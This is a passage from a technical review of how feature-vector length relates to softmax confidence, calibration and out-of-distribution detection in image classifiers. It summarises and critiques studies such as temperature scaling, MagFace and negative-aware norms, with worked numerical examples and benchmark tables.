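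The theorem gives a condition for this equality. Training must raise the cosine between h and the weights of the correct class far enough, and lower it far enough for the other classes. The pattern of active and inactive units then comes to match the binarised row of the correct class, and the L1 length converges to the hidden classifier's maximum logit. If the match is imperfect, the error for any class k has a bound:

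0 ≤ ‖h‖₁ − b_k · h ≤ ‖h‖_∞ · ‖sign(h) − b_k‖₁

Here ‖h‖₁ is the L1 length, ‖h‖_∞ is the largest activation, and sign(h) is +1 for active units and −1 for inactive ones. The last factor is twice the number of units whose sign differs from their entry in b_k.

Suppose the binarised rows are (+1, +1, −1, −1) for cat and (−1, +1, +1, −1) for dog. The feature vector (3, 4, 0, 0) matches the cat row exactly, so its hidden cat logit equals its L1 length, 7. The feature vector (3, 0, 4, 0) also has an L1 length of 7, but it matches neither row, and its hidden logits are −1 for cat and 1 for dog.

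The second vector shows a gap in the argument. Park and colleagues conclude that an unfamiliar input has a smaller L1 length than any familiar one if its hidden confidence is low enough. But the hidden logit is only a lower bound on this length, so an input with low hidden confidence can still have a long feature vector. The conclusion needs the match to hold for unfamiliar inputs too, and the theorem's condition covers only labelled examples. Park and colleagues also rely on earlier learning theory for the premise that classifiers are less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which is a large part of what needs explaining.

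An experiment on a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 supports the theorem's equality on familiar images. As the hidden classifiers became more accurate during training, the difference between the L1 length and the maximum hidden logit shrank. Even where the equality holds, the length equals the maximum logit of the binarised classifier, not the network's own, and a maximum logit can rank inputs differently from softmax confidence.

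### Five ways to label the same images

The theorem does not require meaningful labels, so Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five labelling schemes and used the L1 norm of the last hidden layer to detect images from six other datasets.

| Labels | Separates training images from OOD images? | Does this carry over to test images? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary object classes | Yes | Yes |
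| A separate class for every image | Yes | No |
| A separate class for every image, with altered copies of it as further members | Yes | Yes |
| One of two labels, assigned at random | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | Nothing to carry over |

With random labels, the network can only memorise which image has which label. This was enough to distinguish its training images by feature length, but not new CIFAR-10 images. Detection worked on new images only when each class grouped images that belong together, even if these were just altered copies of one photograph. Park and colleagues also count the single-label network among those that perform equally well on training and test images, but this means little because that network could not detect out-of-distribution images at all.

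These results fit the filtering account if "familiar features" can include details of individual training images. They also show that feature length can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs in a network that has no meaningful class probabilities to calibrate.

The same paper rejects an earlier explanation, that the usual training loss makes the features of familiar images as long as possible. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, feature lengths fell overall during training, but familiar and unfamiliar images remained clearly separated.

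Park and colleagues also found that familiar images had fewer active units than unfamiliar ones, which seems to contradict Dietterich and Guyer's count. However, Park and colleagues counted every activation above zero, and Dietterich and Guyer note that their pattern breaks down for the smallest activations. Unfamiliar images may activate more units, but weakly. The choice of length would then matter. Ten activations of 2 and forty activations of 0.5 both have an L1 length of 20, but their L2 lengths are 6.3 and 3.2. Park and colleagues correct for this effect by dividing the L1 length by the number of active units. Without the correction, the L1 length did little better than guessing in their ImageNet benchmark.

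### Training that ignores length

Self-supervised networks learn from images without labels. A typical method makes two altered copies of an image, such as two different crops, and trains the network to give them similar feature vectors. The loss usually measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which does not depend on their lengths. Unfamiliar images nevertheless get shorter vectors. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how this kind of loss moves the vectors during training.

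If changing the length of a vector z doesn't affect the loss, the gradient has no component along z. Each training step therefore moves z at right angles to itself, and by Pythagoras's theorem a step of size s increases its squared length from ‖z‖² to ‖z‖² + s², so z never shrinks. For instance, a step of 1 takes a vector of length 5 to a length of about 5.1. Growth slows as z lengthens, because the gradient for a matching pair has size sin φ / ‖z‖, where φ is the angle between the two vectors.

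Vectors that receive more updates should therefore end up longer. Draganov and colleagues simulated this with four classes. The first class supplied about half the samples, the second about a quarter, and so on. The more common classes ended up with longer vectors on average. In a simulation with equally common classes, vectors pointing in a crowded direction also tended to be longer.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 512 epochs with two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SimSiam, produced feature vectors with slightly smaller L2 lengths for CIFAR-10 test images than for the training images, and substantially smaller lengths for CIFAR-100 images. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the CIFAR-10 images had the shorter vectors. This reversal is the most convincing part of the result because it rules out the possibility that one dataset produces shorter vectors in every network.

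Length was also informative among familiar images. A nearest-neighbour classifier that compared vectors only by cosine was more accurate on images with longer vectors. About 50 people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image, and they agreed more often on the images with longer vectors. Cosine ignores length, so in these networks length carries information that the direction of a single vector does not.

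The gradient argument explains less than these measurements might suggest. It assumes that each vector can move independently, but a real network produces all of them from shared weights. With suitable weight decay, which almost all self-supervised methods use, the lengths gradually decreased during training, and in SimSiam they could shrink even without it. More importantly, the network was not trained on the CIFAR-10 test images or the CIFAR-100 images, so the argument works only if growth spreads through the shared weights more to images that resemble the training data than to those that don't. Draganov and colleagues leave open whether theory can tie a vector's length to its input's distance from the training data. Some pretrained models, discussed later, show the reverse pattern.

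### Scaling up the input

By contrast, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost any input x, a ReLU network's softmax confidence on αx approaches 1 as the number α grows, however little αx resembles the training data.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Once α is large enough, the scaled input stays in one region. Each logit then changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. The theorem requires only that no two classes have logits with the same linear part in any region, and Hein and colleagues consider a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained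 network.

Feature magnitude must grow as well. The gap between the logits of classes c and k is at most ‖w_c − w_k‖ · ‖h‖ plus a constant from the biases, so it can't increase without limit unless the L2 length of h does. Far enough out, the input therefore appears more familiar than any training image by both signals. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, since dividing the logits by a fixed T only makes confidence approach 1 at a larger α. Networks that compute their logits from how close the input is to stored training points can avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues prove that the probabilities from such a network become nearly equal far from all of those points.

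Pearce and colleagues reply that this kind of outlier matters mostly in two-dimensional illustrations, where moving far away is the obvious way to leave the training data, whereas images, text and audio have bounded input ranges. They also ask whether a digit with magnified pixel intensity should count as OOD. Hein and colleagues had acknowledged that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

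The reply is right about the limit. An image whose brightest pixel has a value of 0.5 can only be doubled before it leaves the permitted range. But a bounded range doesn't guarantee low confidence within it. When Hein and colleagues trained networks to be uncertain about noise images, they could still find high-confidence predictions close to such images by searching for them. Pearce and colleagues exclude deliberately constructed inputs of this kind from their claims. The reply also doesn't cover data without a natural maximum, such as laboratory measurements, which can be a thousand times too large if entered in the wrong unit.

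Input scale can also make a familiar input look unfamiliar, even when inputs have a bounded range. Pearce and colleagues note that magnifying an input to a ReLU network magnifies its features by roughly the same factor. By the same reasoning, halving every pixel value should roughly halve the feature vector if the biases are small. A dim photograph of a familiar cat would then have a shorter feature vector and lower softmax confidence than a bright photograph of the same cat.

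## Experiments on in-distribution calibration

The standard training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as feature vectors get longer, even after a network classifies every training image correctly. For one image the loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. In the three-class network with weight vectors at 120 degrees, an image whose feature vector lies along the weight vector of its correct class has a loss of 0.37 at length 1, 0.02 at length 3 and 0.0002 at length 6. The loss never reaches zero, so a longer vector always reduces it further.

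Only mistakes limit this growth, because when the correct class is one of the other two, the loss rises from 1.9 at length 1 to 9.0 at length 6. But a large network soon makes almost no mistakes on its training images, though it still makes them on new ones. Suppose it gets 10% of new images wrong, and all feature vectors have the same length and lie along a weight vector. The average loss on new images is then lowest at length 1.93, where confidence and accuracy are both 90%. If training increases the length to 6, confidence rises to 99.98% while accuracy stays at 90%.

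Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 became better at choosing classes while becoming worse at assigning probabilities. When they lowered the learning rate at epoch 250, the test error and test loss both dropped. The loss then rose again, while the error improved from 29% to 27%. They also found higher ECE in deeper and wider networks and in networks trained with less weight decay. Adding weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point of best accuracy. They don't claim that any of these factors causes overconfidence, although weight decay does limit the size of the logits.

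In *Angular Visual Hardness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of network on ImageNet for 90 epochs and measured the feature vectors' length (L2 norm) and their angle to the correct class's weight vector on validation images. The average angle stopped improving early. The average length rose slowly for 30 epochs, then steeply when the learning rate first dropped. Chen and colleagues conjecture that training first aligns the feature vectors and then lengthens them. But accuracy climbed at the same time as length. Length alone can't change the predicted class when biases are negligible, so some angles must still have been improving even though the average hardly moved.

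### One temperature for the whole network

Temperature scaling undoes the excess growth after training. The version that Guo and colleagues tested has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, with T = 1, and keep some labelled images aside.
2. Freeze the network and compute its logits for those held-out images.
3. Find the T that minimises the average of −log p_y when all logits are divided by T.
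4. Divide the logits of every later input by this T.

In the example with length 6, the best T is 6/1.93, or 3.11, which lowers the confidence from 99.98% to 90%. The search is over a single number and takes a fraction of a second. Dividing the logits by T can't affect accuracy, because the largest logit stays the largest.

| Network and data (2017) | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
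| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Text classifier, 20 Newsgroups | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Text classifier, Reuters | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Guo and colleagues also tried a separate factor for each class, but the fitted factors were nearly equal. A full matrix of factors overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet to 25.49%. Most of the miscalibration was therefore an error of scale shared by the whole network, which a single factor could correct. We can't infer from this whether the differences in length between inputs are informative, because a common T preserves their ratios.

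The link between size and overconfidence doesn't hold for every later architecture. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) cites a 2021 comparison by Minderer and colleagues in which Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers were accurate and well calibrated. Smaller convolutional networks still benefit from correction. In Ray and Srivastava's CIFAR-10 experiments, such a network had an ECE of 4.1% without temperature scaling and 2.7% with it.

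Their method, VOLTA, reached 1.0%. It feeds the output of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet into a small encoder and scales each resulting feature vector to an L2 length of 1, so feature magnitude does not affect the probabilities. The logits are the cosines between this vector and one unit-length vector per class, divided by a learned temperature. A second temperature, fitted on held-out data, corrects the remaining error.

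The result would show that good in-distribution calibration doesn't need feature magnitude, but the evidence for it is weak. In the ablation study, the full model has a calibration error of 2.4%, and removing the adaptive temperature lowers it to 0.7%. The competing methods also appear to have been trained on CIFAR-10 alone, without the benefit of ImageNet. Finally, the reported error of 1.0% is no better than the 0.83% that plain temperature scaling reached in 2017.

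### Calibration and refinement

Feature magnitude could replace softmax confidence for this task if each length were converted to a probability. For a length of 5, one can report how often the network was right on held-out images with lengths near 5. Isotonic regression, one of the methods Guo and colleagues compared, does this systematically by fitting a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Suppose equally many held-out images have lengths of 5, 7 and 9, and the network is right on 60%, 80% and 70% of them, respectively. Because accuracy drops at 9, the method merges the last two groups and assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.75.

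After such a fit on enough held-out images, nearly any score is well calibrated on similar data. Even a random number would be, since the fitted curve would be almost flat at the overall accuracy. A low ECE would therefore be little evidence that magnitude is useful. Its usefulness depends on how well it separates right predictions from wrong ones, which statisticians call refinement.

The Brier score measures calibration and refinement together. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. (The multi-class version applies the same idea to the probabilities of all classes.) If one groups predictions that share the same confidence s_m, and a_m is the accuracy in group m, the score splits exactly:

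Brier = Σ_m (n_m / n) · (s_m − a_m)² + Σ_m (n_m / n) · a_m (1 − a_m)

The first sum is the calibration error, which a fitted curve can remove. The second is the refinement term, which is zero only if the predictions within each group are all right or all wrong. Assigning better probabilities to the same groups doesn't change this term.

For the twenty predictions in the earlier ECE example (eight of ten right at confidence 0.95, six of ten at 0.60), the calibration term is 0.011 and the refinement term is 0.200. Lowering 0.95 to 0.80 removes the calibration term but leaves the refinement term unchanged. Assigning a confidence of 0.70 to all twenty would also give perfect calibration, with a refinement term of 0.210, so this classifier's confidence was barely better than no ranking.

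Now suppose the same twenty inputs fall into two groups by feature magnitude, and the network is right on all ten with large magnitude and four of the ten with small magnitude. Mapping the two magnitudes to 1.0 and 0.4 gives a refinement term of 0.120, so magnitude would be the better basis for a probability. If the network were instead right on seven of the ten inputs in each group, the term would be 0.210 and magnitude would be useless, however well one fitted the curve.

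Magnitude may do worse than confidence here, because errors are common near the boundary between two classes, where softmax confidence falls but magnitude need not. However, a blurred or badly lit image may activate all its features weakly, and then low magnitude would be a useful warning of error.

### Does length reflect difficulty?

Chen and colleagues tested whether images that people find hard have shorter feature vectors. Their measure of difficulty was the share of annotators who had picked an image as an example of its labelled class. For a ResNet-50 on about 30,000 ImageNet validation images, they report these rank correlations with the annotators' choices, ignoring the sign:

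| Quantity | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Angle to the correct class, relative to the angles to all classes | 0.36 |
| Softmax probability of the correct class | 0.325 |
| L2 feature magnitude | 0.0017 |

This result doesn't support the broad claim that length is uninformative about difficulty, although later papers cite it as evidence for that. The comparison is uneven because the angle and the probability are computed using the correct label, which a deployed classifier doesn't have, while the length is computed without it. Chen and colleagues also normalised the lengths within each class, which removes any differences in length between easy and hard classes.

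The result also depends on the architecture. In AlexNet and VGG-19, hard images had visibly shorter feature vectors throughout training. The gap was not obvious in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which have shortcut connections that let information skip layers. The self-supervised networks of Draganov and colleagues also had longer vectors for images that annotators agreed on.

Chen and colleagues also report the correlation for length within five bands of difficulty, and these figures look too small to be right. The hardest band, with 837 images, has a correlation of 0.0013, whereas two unrelated quantities would typically show a correlation of about 0.03 by chance in a sample of that size. All five values are about a twentieth of what chance would produce, or smaller, so the table probably contains a mistake. The plots support the weaker claim that any relation in ResNet-50 is slight.

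Human difficulty is also not quite the right target, because calibration is measured against whether this particular network is right, and a network can be reliable on images that people disagree about.

### Making length meaningful in face recognition

In face recognition, length does track difficulty when the training loss requires it. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) designed *MagFace* so that the L2 magnitude of a feature vector would indicate how recognisable a face is, without any labels for image quality. They started from ArcFace, a widely used loss that computes its logits from the cosines alone. ArcFace adds a fixed margin m to the angle θ between a face's feature vector and the weight vector of the correct person, so the network must bring the two vectors closer than it otherwise would.

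MagFace makes this margin grow with the length a of the feature vector, and adds a penalty g(a) that shrinks as the vector gets longer:

loss = −log [ exp(s cos(θ + m(a))) / (exp(s cos(θ + m(a))) + Σ_j exp(s cos θ_j)) ] + λ g(a)

Here s and λ are constants and j runs over the other people in the training set. Length affects the loss only through m and g: a longer vector raises the loss through m and lowers it through g. A sharp frontal photograph lies close to its weight vector, so a larger margin adds little to the loss and the vector grows to reduce g. A blurred face seen from the side lies further away, so a larger margin adds more to the loss and its vector stays short. Meng and colleagues prove that, for suitable m and g, each face has a single best length, which increases as the face moves closer to its own class and further from the others.

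The MagFace experiments used 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people for training and compared the length of the feature vector with the difficulty of the image in 512 training images. Under MagFace, long vectors lay close to their class and short ones further away. Under ordinary softmax training, the loss on an image was almost independent of its vector's length, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' result for ResNet-50. MagFace had only a small effect on recognition, raising accuracy on a benchmark of faces in varied poses from 92.72% with ArcFace to 92.87%.

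At the optimum, a MagFace feature's length depends only on the angles, so for a training face it adds no information to them. But the length can also be computed for people outside the training set, for whom the network has no weight vector and therefore no angle to measure. MagFace is consistent with Chen and colleagues' study, because ordinary training does little to make length follow difficulty, but a suitable loss can do so. MagFace's length measures an image's quality for face matching, and turning it into a calibrated probability would still require a fitted curve.

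### Splitting length into a fixed and a variable part

In *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (NeurIPS 2021), Tian, Yung and colleagues applied a similar idea to calibration. They attribute overconfidence on shifted data, such as noisy photographs, to a length that hardly responds to the shift. When they trained an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-100, the average length was nearly the same for clean and noisy images, while the average cosines diverged. The ECE rose most while length was growing. During training, length and ECE correlated at 0.78 to 0.87 in four networks. This is weak evidence of causation, since any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate.

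Their remedy treats the length as the sum of a fixed part, which every training image needs for a low loss, and a part that depends on the input. The network computes its logits from an effective length

N = (‖Δx‖ + β) / α

where Δx is the feature vector and α and β are two numbers that it learns along with its weights. A penalty keeps α close to 1. Since β supplies length to every image, ‖Δx‖ no longer has to be large for all of them and can vary more.

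After training, Tian and colleagues refit β on held-out familiar images. This differs from choosing a temperature. Suppose α = 1 and β = 10, and two images have ‖Δx‖ of 4 and 1, so their effective lengths are 14 and 11. A temperature of 2 would reduce these to 7 and 5.5, with the same ratio as before. Lowering β to 3 instead gives 7 and 4, so the image with the shorter vector loses proportionally more confidence. A last step multiplies β by 1 − exp(−c‖Δx‖), which removes most of the offset for very short vectors. (They want this factor to be 0.9 at one standard deviation below the average length, but the formula they print for c makes it 0.1.)

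The results for a Wide ResNet-28-10, averaged over ten runs, were as follows. The deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

| ECE | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% | 23.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 1.0% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Decomposed length | 1.8% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 8.1% |

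The figures for the decomposed length use the β that minimised ECE on held-out data. Choosing β by likelihood instead gave 0.8% on clean CIFAR-10 and 8.5% on the corrupted images. The corrupted images come from the same classes as the clean ones, with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. Accuracy barely changed.

The improvement on clean data proves little, because the decomposed network had a parameter fitted on held-out images and the ordinary one did not. The improvement on corrupted data is more interesting. In a ResNet trained this way, the average length fell from 0.73 on clean images to 0.28 under Gaussian noise, and accuracy fell from 95% to 47%. Across the corruptions, length and accuracy correlated at 0.9. But these are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show that length identifies the individual images the network gets wrong.

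Tian and colleagues designed another experiment to test detection, but it also bears on whether feature length contains information about errors. In an ordinary ResNet-18, length separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 90%, but the AUROC was only 67% for misclassified CIFAR-10 images alone. The misclassified images must therefore tend to have shorter feature vectors than the other CIFAR-10 images, so length in an ordinary network does contain some information about errors. The AUROC for cosine similarity dropped further, from 94% to 57%, which suggests that the angle contains more.

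Tian and colleagues also tested whether length matters by shrinking every feature vector in a trained network to length 1. Accuracy stayed at 95.4%, but the ECE rose from 2.5% to 89.3%. This shrinking has the same effect as a very high temperature, so it would ruin calibration even if all the lengths had been equal. The informative test would give every input the average length and then refit T. The reported figures are also doubtful, because the average entropy without length is 4.54 and the maximum for ten classes is 2.30 nats (3.32 bits).

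### A temperature for each input

Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, leave the classifier unchanged and predict a separate temperature for each input. They object to a single temperature because it usually lowers the confidence of every prediction, including correct ones. Feature magnitude acts as an inverse temperature, so their method in effect corrects each input's feature magnitude.

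A small second network predicts the temperature T. Its autoencoder compresses the feature vector and estimates how typical the compressed vector is of each class, and the network computes T from those estimates. Joy and colleagues train it with cross-entropy on held-out images, so a correct prediction by the classifier pushes T down and an incorrect one pushes it up. Training it on the classifier's own training images wouldn't work, because nearly all predictions there are correct and T would keep shrinking.

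| ECE, Wide ResNet-28-10 | No scaling | One temperature | Temperature per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.15% | 0.93% | 0.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.76% | 3.76% | 2.95% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 15.70% | 12.19% | 12.03% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 18.63% | 12.28% | 12.17% |

Most of the improvement on clean images comes from the single temperature. On corrupted images, the extra gain for this network is smaller than the variation between runs. A ResNet-50 improved more on corrupted CIFAR-10 (from 12.72% to 10.86%), but its results also varied more between runs.

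The table also provides a rough version of the baseline that Tian and colleagues left out. With a single temperature fitted on clean images, the ECE on corrupted images is still about 12%, compared with their 6.7% and 8.1%. The comparison is loose because the two papers trained their networks separately, but it suggests that the decomposed length improves calibration on shifted data in a way that a single temperature can't.

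Joy and colleagues also checked the ranking of predictions, which is closer to refinement. They measured the classifier's accuracy on the predictions it keeps as it rejects more of the least confident ones. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, this score was 93.96 without scaling, 93.62 with one temperature and 94.03 with a temperature per input. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the scores were 79.84, 79.58 and 81.26. The single temperature improved calibration but slightly worsened the ranking, and the per-input temperature improved both, though not by much.

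These gains show that an ordinary network's feature magnitudes are not the best possible inverse temperatures. But the missing information may not be in the magnitude, because the second network receives the whole feature vector, including its direction. Giving it only the vector's length would separate the effect of magnitude from that of direction. Joy and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress.

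### Classes missing from the test set

All the calibration figures above, including those for corrupted images, come from test sets that contain only classes the network learned. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the held-out and test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

This assumption fails for unfamiliar classes, even when confidence comes from a curve fitted to feature magnitude. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks was right on 80% of held-out images whose feature vectors had length 5. It would then also assign a confidence of 0.8 to an aeroplane whose feature vector has length 5.

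Two networks could also behave identically on every cat, dog and truck, and so have the same ECE and Brier score, while one gives unfamiliar aeroplanes feature vectors of length 2 and the other gives them length 6. If familiar images mostly have lengths between 4 and 8, magnitude can be used to detect the aeroplanes in the first network but not in the second. Magnitude may therefore be valuable for detection even if it adds nothing to confidence on familiar images. VOLTA discards magnitude with no apparent harm to calibration, but any resulting loss in detection could not have affected its ECE.

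## Comparisons of detection scores on the same trained network

To compare detection scores fairly, researchers compute several post-hoc scores on the same familiar and unfamiliar images using one fixed, trained network, then compare the scores' AUROC and FPR95. All the scores start from the same activations, so any difference in the results comes from how each score uses them.

Which score works better can depend on the images. In the earlier 120-degree example, length and softmax confidence ranked a short aligned feature vector and a longer boundary vector in opposite orders. Length gives the correct order if the aligned vector comes from an unfamiliar image and the boundary vector from a familiar one, and softmax confidence does if the images are swapped.

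### Length and the number of active units

Park and colleagues, whose theorem links L1 length to a hidden classifier, also compared it with other scores in 2023. These are their averages over five OOD collections for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet:

| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: AUROC | FPR95 | ImageNet, ResNet-50: AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.7% | 53.2% | 86.9% | 50.1% |
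| Maximum logit | 86.8% | 47.9% | 90.1% | 42.3% |
| Energy score | 86.7% | 47.2% | 90.4% | 39.6% |
| L1 feature magnitude | 92.4% | 43.0% | 58.0% | 95.2% |
| Negative-aware norm | 95.0% | 30.1% | 92.3% | 31.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the plain L1 norm of the features beats softmax confidence on both measures. On ImageNet, it is hardly better than a random score, which would accept 95% of unfamiliar images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

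The negative-aware norm in the last row is the L1 length divided by the number of active units (those above zero), which is the average activation of those units. For example, ten activations of 2 and forty of 0.5 both have an L1 length of 20, but their negative-aware norms are 2 and 0.5.

The division helps because familiar images tend to have fewer active units. According to Park and colleagues, training raises the activations of some units for a given class and lowers those of others. A ReLU unit can't go below zero, so lower activations barely change the L1 length, but they do increase the number of inactive units. If familiar images produce a few strong activations and unfamiliar images produce many weak ones, the differences in number and strength can cancel in the sum.

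The ImageNet result is therefore evidence for sparsity as much as for magnitude. Park and colleagues conclude that inactive units account for most of the separation. Their ablation only compares the norm with and without the division, so it doesn't show how well the count of active units would perform alone.

The near-chance figure may also not hold for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The ResNet-50 learned its features with a contrastive loss, which brings images of the same class together and moves those of different classes apart. Park and colleagues then froze the features and added the classification layer, so the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards longer feature vectors, never acted on the features.

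On a ResNet-50 trained without labels, which has no softmax confidence, the negative-aware norm still reached an AUROC of 87.6%. But its performance also depends on the network. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports pretrained models whose feature norms violate the score's basic assumption.

### Measuring the norm in another layer

In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2023) found that the last layers aren't always the best place to measure feature magnitude. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images strongly activated the last block of layers, so their feature norms overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 images. The two groups were much easier to separate using norms from one block earlier.

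The best block has to be found without any OOD images, so Yu and colleagues make substitutes from the training data:

1. Cut each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the tiles. This destroys the object but keeps the colours and textures.
2. For each block, set negative activations to zero, compute the L2 norm of each channel over all positions in the image, and average these norms over the channels.
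3. Divide the norm of each original image by the norm of its shuffled version, and average this ratio over the training set.
4. Choose the block with the highest average ratio, and use its norm as the detection score.

They report these average AUROCs, over six OOD collections for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet:

| Network | Training data | Selected block | Softmax confidence | Energy score | Selected norm |
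|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | second to last | 91.9% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | second to last | 91.8% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | third to last | 88.7% | 91.7% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | second to last | 82.0% | 86.2% | 91.6% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | last | 81.2% | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | last | 81.6% | 87.5% | 90.3% |

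The selected norm beats softmax confidence in all six networks. In each network, this norm is computed from activation maps that still have a value for every position in the image, not from the feature vector h. In four of the six, the maps come from an earlier block than the last. These results therefore don't show that the length of h, which appears in the softmax formula, is a good detector.

Results also differed widely between the OOD collections included in the averages. With ResNet-18, the selected norm had an AUROC of 98.7% on house numbers but only 84.6% on photographs of places, where softmax confidence reached 88.4%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to visual complexity. Images of house numbers contain little detail and activate few filters, while detailed photographs activate many. The norm may therefore partly detect simplicity rather than unfamiliarity, so a familiar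 object in a plain or poor-quality image could also get a low score.

In another experiment, they kept the angles and class weights in the logit formula but replaced the length of h with the selected norm. This raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 91.9% to 94.7% in ResNet-18, from 91.8% to 93.6% in Wide ResNet and from 88.7% to 90.6% in VGG-11. This unusually direct test of the role of length in softmax confidence suggests that the length of h is not the best inverse temperature for detection in these networks. However, the replacement can also change the average length and therefore the overall temperature, which can by itself change how the images rank by confidence. Rescaling the new norms to the old average would control for this.

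Adding the angles back didn't always help. In ResNet-18, the energy score with the replaced norm reached 96.7%, compared with 94.4% for the norm alone. In Wide ResNet, it reached 94.9%, compared with 97.3%.

### Scores that combine length and angle

Without biases, the maximum logit is ‖h‖ · ‖w_c‖ · cos θ_c, where c is the predicted class, so it depends on both the magnitude of the feature vector h and its angle to the weight vector w_c. For example, if all weight vectors have length 1, a feature vector of length 5 with a cosine of 0.6 gets a score of 3, the same as a perfectly aligned vector of length 3.

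The energy score combines the same quantities. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it as a smooth approximation of the maximum logit, so the two scores tend to give similar results.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, call the maximum logit and the energy score "magnitude aware" and recommend them over other scores. They credit Vaze and colleagues (2022) with using the maximum logit to preserve magnitude and with observing that unfamiliar inputs tend to have features of smaller magnitude. They don't class softmax confidence as magnitude aware, although it also depends on feature magnitude. Their experiments therefore compare different ways of using magnitude rather than testing whether using it helps.

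With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the magnitude-aware scores performed slightly better than softmax confidence. Across six OOD datasets, the AUROC was 93.4% for softmax confidence, 94.4% for the maximum logit and 94.5% for the energy score. On four tests that used classes held out of training as the OOD data, the average AUROCs were 88.9%, 90.3% and 90.3%, respectively.

The lead of the magnitude-aware scores depends on how the network was trained. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with the label divided between their classes. After Mixup training, softmax confidence scored highest on the six OOD collections, at 87.8%, against 86.6% for the maximum logit and 83.5% for the energy score. The magnitude-aware scores kept their lead on held-out classes.

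Wang and colleagues also ran larger tests with ResNet-50, which tested new classes separately from familiar classes with a changed appearance. For new classes, all three scores averaged 80.7%. The energy score was clearly better only on some of the changed images, mainly paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, where it reached 87.0%, compared with 80.5% for softmax confidence.

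Whether that is an advantage depends on the application. A drawing of a dog still shows a dog, and a user may want the classifier to accept the drawing if it predicts the right class. When Wang and colleagues used a measure that rewards accepting correctly classified images and rejecting misclassified ones, softmax confidence scored slightly higher (0.661) than the maximum logit (0.658) and the energy score (0.655). These results don't support their general conclusion that magnitude-aware scores are consistently the best.

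### Near and far unfamiliar images

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared the scores on four benchmarks with separate averages for near-OOD and far-OOD images. Its results also include softmax confidence after temperature scaling, the method Guo and colleagues used for calibration:

| AUROC | Near: softmax | Near: softmax, scaled | Near: energy | Far: softmax | Far: softmax, scaled | Far: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
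| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 88.1% | 87.6% | 90.7% | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 80.9% | 80.9% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3% | 83.7% | 82.5% | 90.1% | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% | 77.1% | 75.9% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 89.5% |

The energy score detects far-OOD images better than unscaled softmax confidence on all four benchmarks, by up to 4.2 points, but it detects near-OOD images better only on CIFAR-100. The maximum logit performs almost identically to the energy score, with 76.5% for near-OOD and 89.6% for far-OOD images on the full ImageNet benchmark. This pattern fits the familiarity hypothesis, because an unfamiliar breed of dog can activate most of the features of a familiar one and so lower the maximum logit only slightly.

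Temperature scaling improves detection with softmax confidence in every column, and on near-OOD images the scaled version matches or beats the energy score. Although it was designed for calibration, temperature scaling also helped detection slightly in these networks. Changing the temperature can also make a ranking worse.

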